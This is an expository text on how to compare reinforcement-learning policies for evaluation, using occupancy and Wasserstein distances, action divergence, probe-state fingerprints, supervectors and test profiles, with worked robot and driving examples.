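Unlike a tester searching for failures, an evaluator comparing two policies does not have to define failure first. If two driving policies with the same average return brake at different moments, a comparison can reveal this before anyone has decided which moment is better. The evaluator can use a distance, which is a single number for how much two policies differ, or behavioural fingerprints, which describe each policy with a fixed-length list of numbers.

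### Distance between occupancies

The occupancy measure $d$ gives the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. The total variation distance between the occupancies of two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{TV}(d,d')=\tfrac12\sum_{s,a}|d(s,a)-d'(s,a)|=\tfrac12\lVert d-d'\rVert_1$$

The total variation distance between two policies' occupancies is 0 when the policies spend the same share of their time on each state-action pair and 1 when they have no pair in common. At a distance of 0.01, moving 1% of one policy's time to other pairs would reproduce the other policy's occupancy.

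This distance limits how far apart the two expected returns can be. Expected return is the occupancy weighted by reward and divided by $1-\gamma$, so

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi')|=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big|\sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)\Big|\le\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert d-d'\rVert_1$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, a total variation distance of 0.01 allows a gap of at most $100\times0.02=2$. The gap is exactly 2 if the 1% of time moves from pairs worth 1 to pairs worth −1, and zero if it moves between pairs with equal rewards. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound of this kind to work out how far the return predicted by a learned model of the environment can be from the true one.

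The inequality implies that two policies with equal occupancies have equal expected returns, but the converse does not hold. Suppose a patrol robot can turn left or right at the entrance and then circles that wing of the building forever, earning 1 per step in either wing. A policy that always turns left and one that always turns right have the same return, but they share no state-action pair, so the distance between their occupancies is 1, the largest possible.

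The distance is also hard to estimate for robots, whose states almost never repeat exactly. A simple count would give a distance of 1 even between two batches of runs by the same policy. Grouping similar states avoids this, but the distance then depends on how they are grouped, as test coverage does.

### Equal occupancies and unequal risks

Suppose a delivery robot passes ten junctions in every episode. At each one it can take a safe road, which earns 1, or a shortcut, which earns 2 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1, when there is an accident. Both roads earn 1 on average and lead to the next junction.

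One policy tosses a coin at the start of the episode and then takes either ten safe roads or ten shortcuts. Another tosses a coin at every junction. Both policies take each road half the time at any given junction, so their occupancies are identical.

| | One toss per episode | One toss per junction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of return | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Episodes with at least one accident | 33% | 40% |
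| Episodes with a return of −10 or worse | 3.5% | 1.2% |

The policy that tosses once has fewer episodes with an accident, but about three times as many with three or more accidents, the number needed to bring the return down to −10. Neither the occupancy nor the mean and standard deviation of the return shows this difference.

Such pairs of policies are easy to find. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves that for any policy with memory, there is a memoryless one with the same occupancy if the discount factor is below 1. The proof also covers many undiscounted tasks. The memoryless policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/d(s)$, where $d(s)$ is the total time spent in $s$. This probability is one half everywhere in the junction example, but not in general, because a risky policy may reach some states more often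 than a safe one, which gives its choices there more weight.

The smallest example has one state and two actions, stay and end the episode. Suppose each stay earns 1, without discounting. A policy that counts nine stays and then ends the episode always gets a return of 9. The matching memoryless policy stays with probability 0.9 at each step. Its mean return is also 9, but the standard deviation is about 9.5, and a tenth of its episodes end at the first step.

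The difference at the junctions comes from tying the ten choices together, not from tossing the coin early. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible plans that fix a road at every junction. A robot that drew one of these plans at random before setting off would behave exactly like the one that tosses a coin at each junction. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) uses the same construction to prove that drawing a deterministic policy at the start of each episode can reproduce the occupancy of any memoryless policy.

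An evaluator can recover the missing information by recording each episode's occupancy separately instead of averaging across episodes. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) presents a method for learning the distribution of these single-episode occupancies. The evaluator can then use that distribution to estimate the spread of returns for any reward function, including one chosen after learning ends.

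### Moving one set of trajectories onto another

Comparing whole trajectories would also expose the difference between the two delivery robots. The one that tosses a coin once uses only two of the 1,024 possible plans, so the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions is 0.998, although the distance between their occupancies is zero. But total variation doesn't measure how much two trajectories differ, so a robot arm stopping a millimetre further to the left counts as much as the arm knocking over the table.

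The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to become another. Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, apply it to policies in three steps:

1. Choose an embedding, which is a rule that summarises a trajectory as a point, such as the robot's final position.
2. Choose a cost $C(x,x')$ for moving from one point to another, such as the distance in metres.
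3. Pair the points produced by one policy with those produced by the other, in the right proportions, so that the average cost is as small as possible.

That smallest average cost is the Wasserstein distance:

$$W(P,P')=\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim q}\big[C(x,x')\big]$$

where $q$ ranges over all the ways of pairing the points. Take the earlier policies A and B, and let the embedding be the return itself. Every point of A is at 8, while 90% of B's are at 10 and the rest at −10, so the distance is $0.9\times2+0.1\times18=3.6$, while the difference between the means is zero.

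The choice of embedding determines which differences between policies a comparison can detect. In CliffWalking, the path along the cliff edge and the path along the top row end on the same square, so the distance between them is 0 if the embedding records only the final square. If it records the row in which the agent crosses, the distance is 2. An evaluator looking for near misses should therefore use an embedding that includes the agent's smallest distance from the hazard, which requires some idea of what the hazard is.

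Pacchiano and colleagues used simple embeddings, mainly to steer training towards or away from certain behaviour. Their method also learns functions that give a high score to trajectories that are common under one policy and rare under the other. An evaluator could use these scores to choose which episodes to watch, but couldn't do so from a single distance between the policies.

### Comparing actions in the same states

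A cheaper approach is to show both policies the same states and compare what they would do. If $\mu$ is a reference distribution over states, the expected action divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi'(\cdot|s)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. It can be the total variation distance or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi'(a|s)}$, which is zero for identical probabilities and has no upper limit.

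Small differences in a policy's actions can lead to large differences in the states it visits. Suppose a robot works in a room with a one-way door. One policy never uses the door, and another goes through it with probability 0.01 at each step but otherwise acts identically. In the room, the total variation distance between their action distributions is only 0.01. With $\gamma=0.99$, however, the second policy spends about half of its discounted time on the far side of the door.

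*Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) bounds how much the state occupancies of two policies can differ. If the expected total variation between their actions, measured on the states one policy visits, is at most $\alpha$, then the absolute differences between their state occupancies sum to at most $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. For $\alpha=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 2, which is the largest value possible for any two distributions, so it rules nothing out even for policies that agree on 99% of their actions.

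Two policies can also choose very different actions and still visit the same states. A robot that always takes the safe road and one that always takes the shortcut choose different actions every time, yet they pass the same junctions at the same times. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses this kind of case to show that even large differences in actions don't guarantee differences in the states visited without an assumption about how actions affect the environment.

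*General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) uses small grids to illustrate two problems with comparing policies by their actions. In one grid, two policies differed in a single important action at a doorway, and an action-based measure rated them as very similar even though one never reached the other side. In another, two policies behaved identically everywhere they could go, but the measure rated them as far apart because its reference states included squares that neither could reach, where their actions differed.

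Whether to count those unreachable squares depends on the purpose of the comparison. They don't affect how the policies behave on that grid, but if another controller might hand over control while the robot is on one of them, the policies' disagreement there could be the first sign of a region where a policy is brittle.

### Making training runs agree

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat differences in behaviour between separate runs of one algorithm as a problem to solve during training. They define the behavioural consistency of an algorithm as the expected action divergence between two policies from independent runs:

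$$\mathcal{V}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi'(\cdot|s)\big)\big]$$

The reference distribution $\mu$ is the average state occupancy of the policies that the algorithm produces, and a lower $\mathcal{V}$ means more consistent behaviour.

Their method relies on temperature. Suppose a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Two runs have learned slightly different Q-values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, which in this state differ by at most $\Delta$. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the sums that make each set of probabilities add up to 1, then

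$$\log\frac{\pi_1(a|s)}{\pi_2(a|s)}=\frac{Q_1(s,a)-Q_2(s,a)}{T}+\log\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}$$

Neither term can exceed $\Delta/T$, so the KL divergence is at most $2\Delta/T$. If the Q-values differ by up to 1 and the temperature is 10, the divergence is at most 0.2. Raising the temperature wherever the runs' Q-values differ therefore keeps their policies close.

A training run has no access to another run's Q-values, but many algorithms already train two value networks side by side, and the disagreement between those two serves as a substitute. Across the tasks tested, this disagreement correlated strongly with the disagreement between runs early in training ($R^2=0.77$). The temperature starts high and falls as the disagreement between the two networks shrinks.

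They added the method to a version of SAC and to MAD-SAC, which also trains on data from a learned model of the environment, and tested both on 18 simulated control tasks with ten runs per task. The KL divergence between runs fell by a factor of about 100, and with a well-chosen setting the return didn't fall. At the strictest setting, MAD-SAC lost roughly 5% of its return and SAC lost more than 10%. Uncertainty in return across runs shrank by up to half for MAD-SAC but not for SAC, because a few SAC runs became unstable and failed to learn.

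KL divergence can fall a hundredfold without the policies' preferred actions getting any closer. These policies choose actions from a bell curve around a preferred value. For two curves of equal width $\sigma$ whose centres are $\delta$ apart, the divergence is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the centres stay 1 apart, increasing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the divergence from 50 to 0.5. The method deliberately makes policies more random, so some of the improvement could come from the added randomness.

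Hussing and colleagues therefore also ran the MAD-SAC policies for 100 steps at a time and measured the distances between their actions. These distances fell considerably as well, so the policies had come to behave more alike. The change was visible in one task, in which a simulated two-legged cheetah has to run. Under ordinary training, one policy began with a small hop, another walked at first, and another made a medium-sized hop before a larger jump. With the new method, they all started with a wide jump.

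### Consistent behaviour and sound behaviour

When training produces consistent behaviour from run to run, an engineer who changes a robot's reward and retrains it can more easily tell whether a new gait comes from the change or from chance. Tests of one policy are also a better guide to how the next will behave.

But policies can behave alike and all be wrong. Hussing and colleagues pair the consistency measure with return because an algorithm that always produced the same constant policy would be perfectly consistent. Policies with good returns can still share a flaw, as when several algorithms learned the same shortcut in Pong.

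Consistency between runs can even make a flaw harder to find. Suppose training produces a policy with a certain brittle region 10% of the time. Among ten independent runs, there is about a 65% chance that some have the flaw and others don't, in which case comparing them could reveal it. If all ten runs always behave alike, they all have the flaw 10% of the time and none has it the other 90%, so there is never a disagreement to find. Relay evaluation would also become less informative, because each agent would take over from strangers whose posture was almost the same as its own.

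The experiments measured return and similarity but did not test whether the policies fail from unusual states. More randomness during training might make a policy more robust by exposing it to more situations, or it might lead all the runs to the same fragile gait. Hussing and colleagues leave open when preserving the variety between runs would be better.

### Fingerprints from probe states

A convenient way to compare many policies is to describe each one once and compare the descriptions. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) does this with a small set of probe states. The method feeds each probe state to the policy's network and joins the outputs into one list. This doesn't require running the environment, and the length of the list doesn't depend on the size of the network.

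The pole-balancing experiment used 20 probes. For each probe, the policy gives a probability for each of two actions, so the fingerprint has 40 numbers. The training set came from 1,000 random policies, each run for 100 episodes, and included only those with an average return of 30 or less out of a maximum of 100. A second network learned to predict the distribution of a policy's returns from its fingerprint. The probes started as random noise, and training adjusted them along with the second network to make the predictions more accurate.

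To test whether the fingerprints contained useful information, the researchers repeatedly adjusted new policies in the direction that the second network predicted would raise the return. The policies' returns rose to nearly the maximum, far above any in the training set. The method failed for policies with a hidden layer when the second network was given their raw parameters instead of fingerprints. On Swimmer, a simulated worm, all five policies improved using fingerprints scored higher than the published results of three standard algorithms, including SAC and TD3.

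These results show that a few probes can capture what matters for return. The probes were trained to do this, which makes them less suited to finding hidden flaws. Such a fingerprint might separate policies A and B, because their return distributions differ. But nothing in the training would preserve a difference in behaviour that leaves the returns unchanged, such as how closely a car passes a wall.

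An evaluator who wants to find such differences can choose the probes instead. Pacchiano and colleagues note that if the probes cover only the situations a user cares about, a Wasserstein distance of zero implies that two policies behave the same way in those situations. For a self-driving car, the probes might be 50 scenes with a cyclist ahead and 50 with a child near the kerb.

Each number in such a fingerprint is a behaviour measure, which is what Rachum and colleagues call any function from policies to numbers. Measuring a policy on a fixed set of observations avoids the computation and random variation of running episodes. It also lets researchers calculate how each of the network's parameters affects the behaviour. Rachum and colleagues propose adapting existing explanation methods to use these calculations to trace unwanted behaviour back to the training data that encouraged it, but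 they haven't yet built such a tool.

The definition helps us state precisely what to measure, but it doesn't help us decide what is worth measuring. For example, the number of times a car brakes near cyclists and the number of times it turns left are equally valid behaviour measures under this definition.

Researchers have also used probes inside training algorithms. In *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024) train one network to seek out situations that a second network predicts badly. These situations change as the second network learns, so the researchers give the exploring network an up-to-date fingerprint of the second network.

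### Fingerprints from visited states

Probe states reveal what a policy would do but not where its actions would take it. Kanervisto and colleagues therefore built a fingerprint from the states a policy visits, which they call a policy supervector. They borrowed the method from speaker recognition, where it describes a person's voice. It has four steps:

1. Run every policy for many episodes and pool all the states.
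2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the pool. This gives a set of shared bell curves, each covering one part of the state space.
3. For each policy, move the centre of every curve towards the average of that policy's own states nearby.
4. Join the adjusted centres into one long list.

The number of states decides how far a centre moves. If a policy has $n_k$ states near curve $k$, with average $E_k$, the new centre is

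$$\hat\mu_k=\frac{n_k}{n_k+16}\,E_k+\frac{16}{n_k+16}\,\mu_k$$

where $\mu_k$ is the shared centre and 16 is a setting that the researchers chose. If the shared centre is 0 and the policy's states average 2, then 48 states move the centre to 1.5, but four states move it only to 0.4. This keeps a handful of unusual states from distorting the fingerprint.

The researchers tested the method on five simple control tasks, saving 100 versions of a PPO agent from each of three training runs per task. Supervectors with 64 curves gave more stable distances from few episodes than most alternatives. Counting states on a grid worked well in small tasks, but on BipedalWalker it used up all 64 gigabytes of the computer's memory.

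They also used supervectors to map about 30,000 policies from four training algorithms. Two evolutionary methods, which try random changes, produced a wide range of behaviour. On the more complicated tasks, PPO's policies formed thin trails on the map, which is consistent with PPO's limit on how much each update can change the policy.

One of their tests checked whether larger distances between policies went with larger differences in average return. This is a reasonable first check, because policies with very different returns must behave differently. But it can't show whether the method separates policies with the same return, which someone looking for hidden flaws needs it to do. The grid examples are better evidence for that, since comparing visited states separated two optimal policies that took different routes.

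Supervectors can also miss differences in how much time policies spend in each part of the environment, because the method adjusts only the centres of the curves, not their weights. Suppose two robots work in the same two rooms and stand in the same places within each, but one spends 90% of its time in the first room and the other 90% in the second. With thousands of states from each, their supervectors would be almost identical, even if the second room were hazardous. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that one could adjust the weights too, which should fix this. But like occupancy, supervectors ignore the order of states and which ones occur in the same episode, so they couldn't distinguish the two delivery robots.

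*LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) uses fingerprints of this general kind to choose among stored policies. Given a written description of a task, it retrieves policies trained for similar purposes. It then predicts each policy's performance from an embedding based on successor features, which summarise the states a policy is expected to reach. If no single policy is suitable, it combines several. It does all of this without running a policy in the environment.

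In simple grid worlds where only immediate rewards mattered, the results matched and sometimes exceeded those of training a new policy. They got worse when success depended on planning many steps ahead. The system can't make up for situations missing from the stored records. It predicts performance, so a policy with a high predicted score could still have any of the flaws that a high average return can hide.

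### Profiles of test results

A fingerprint can also consist of results on a fixed set of tests. Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite) runs a learning algorithm on small tasks, each designed to isolate an ability such as memory or exploration, and reports a separate score for each ability. An evaluator can build a similar profile for one trained policy by running it in several altered versions of its environment. For example, DQN's profile from its Pong scores against the normal and frozen opponents is (19, −15), while IMPALA's is (9, 6).

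Profiles are easier to interpret than distances because each number belongs to a named test. The tests can cover different kinds of flaw, such as failures when started from other agents' states, the smallest margin in ordinary runs, and the spread of returns after one more training update. *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Nkhumise, 2026) proposes evaluating algorithms for robots on exploration and robustness as well as reward. Its measures include the distance an algorithm travels through the space of policies to reach the best one, and the share of that movement that brings improvement. These describe how efficiently an algorithm learns, so they would not by themselves reveal a flaw in the final policy.

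Each entry in a profile is usually an average, so it has the same drawbacks as average return. Long profiles also show some differences by chance. Suppose two policies both have a true success rate of 90% on each of 50 tests, and an evaluator runs each test 20 times per policy. Their measured success rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more on about three of the tests. The evaluator should repeat any test that shows a surprising gap before trying to explain it.

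### What a set of probes can miss

Suppose two policies differ only in a region that makes up a share $q$ of the states from which the evaluator draws probes. As with rare failures, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent probes lands in the region is $1-(1-q)^n$. If the region's share is 1%, the chance with 300 probes is $1-0.99^{300}\approx95\%$. With 20 probes, the number Harb and colleagues used for pole balancing, it would be 18% if the probes were drawn at random.

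Those figures depend on the probes being independent and the policies differing clearly enough to notice. Neighbouring states in an episode are often nearly identical, so 300 consecutive frames from one drive may be only as informative as a few independent probes. If the evaluator sees only the chosen action and not its probability, a policy that brakes 60% of the time may look the same on one try as one that brakes 90% of the time.

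The 1% is a share of the sampled states. If the evaluator takes probes only from ordinary successful runs, a region those runs never enter has a share of zero, and no number of probes will show what either policy does there. Taking some probes from other agents' trajectories, or from states just after a disturbance, may reach such regions.

Even when the probes include states where two policies differ sharply, averaging can hide the difference. If the policies disagree completely on three of 300 probes and agree on the rest, the mean total variation between their actions is 0.01. The mean is also 0.01 if the total variation is 0.01 on every probe. In the first case, one policy could be accelerating a car towards a stationary lorry, while the second case is probably harmless. An evaluator should therefore look at the largest differences as well as the mean.

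### Deciding which policy is flawed

The total variation and Wasserstein distances between two policies stay the same when the policies are swapped, so they can't identify which policy is flawed. KL divergence can change when the policies are swapped, but only because the evaluator then averages over the other policy's actions, so it doesn't show which policy is better either.

After a routine update that should have changed little, a large distance between the new policy and a trusted one suggests that something has gone wrong. But distance alone doesn't show whether the new policy is better or worse, because a policy can move away from a trusted one by improving on it, and one that stays close may have inherited the trusted policy's flaws.

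Taking a vote among several policies isn't reliable either. In the Pong example, the algorithms that relied on the shortcut would have outvoted IMPALA.

The evaluator can use disagreements to decide where to test next. Suppose one driving policy brakes in a certain state and another swerves. The evaluator can start both from that state many times and record what happens. If one nearly always succeeds and the other usually fails, the state lies in a region where the failing policy is brittle. Testing only where the policies disagree takes far fewer runs than testing both from every probe, but it can miss flaws they share.

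If both policies succeed, the difference between them may be harmless, or it may concern something that the definition of success leaves out. For example, one policy may leave cyclists one metre of room when overtaking and another may leave two. Even if neither has ever hit anyone, a person still has to decide how much room a cyclist should have.
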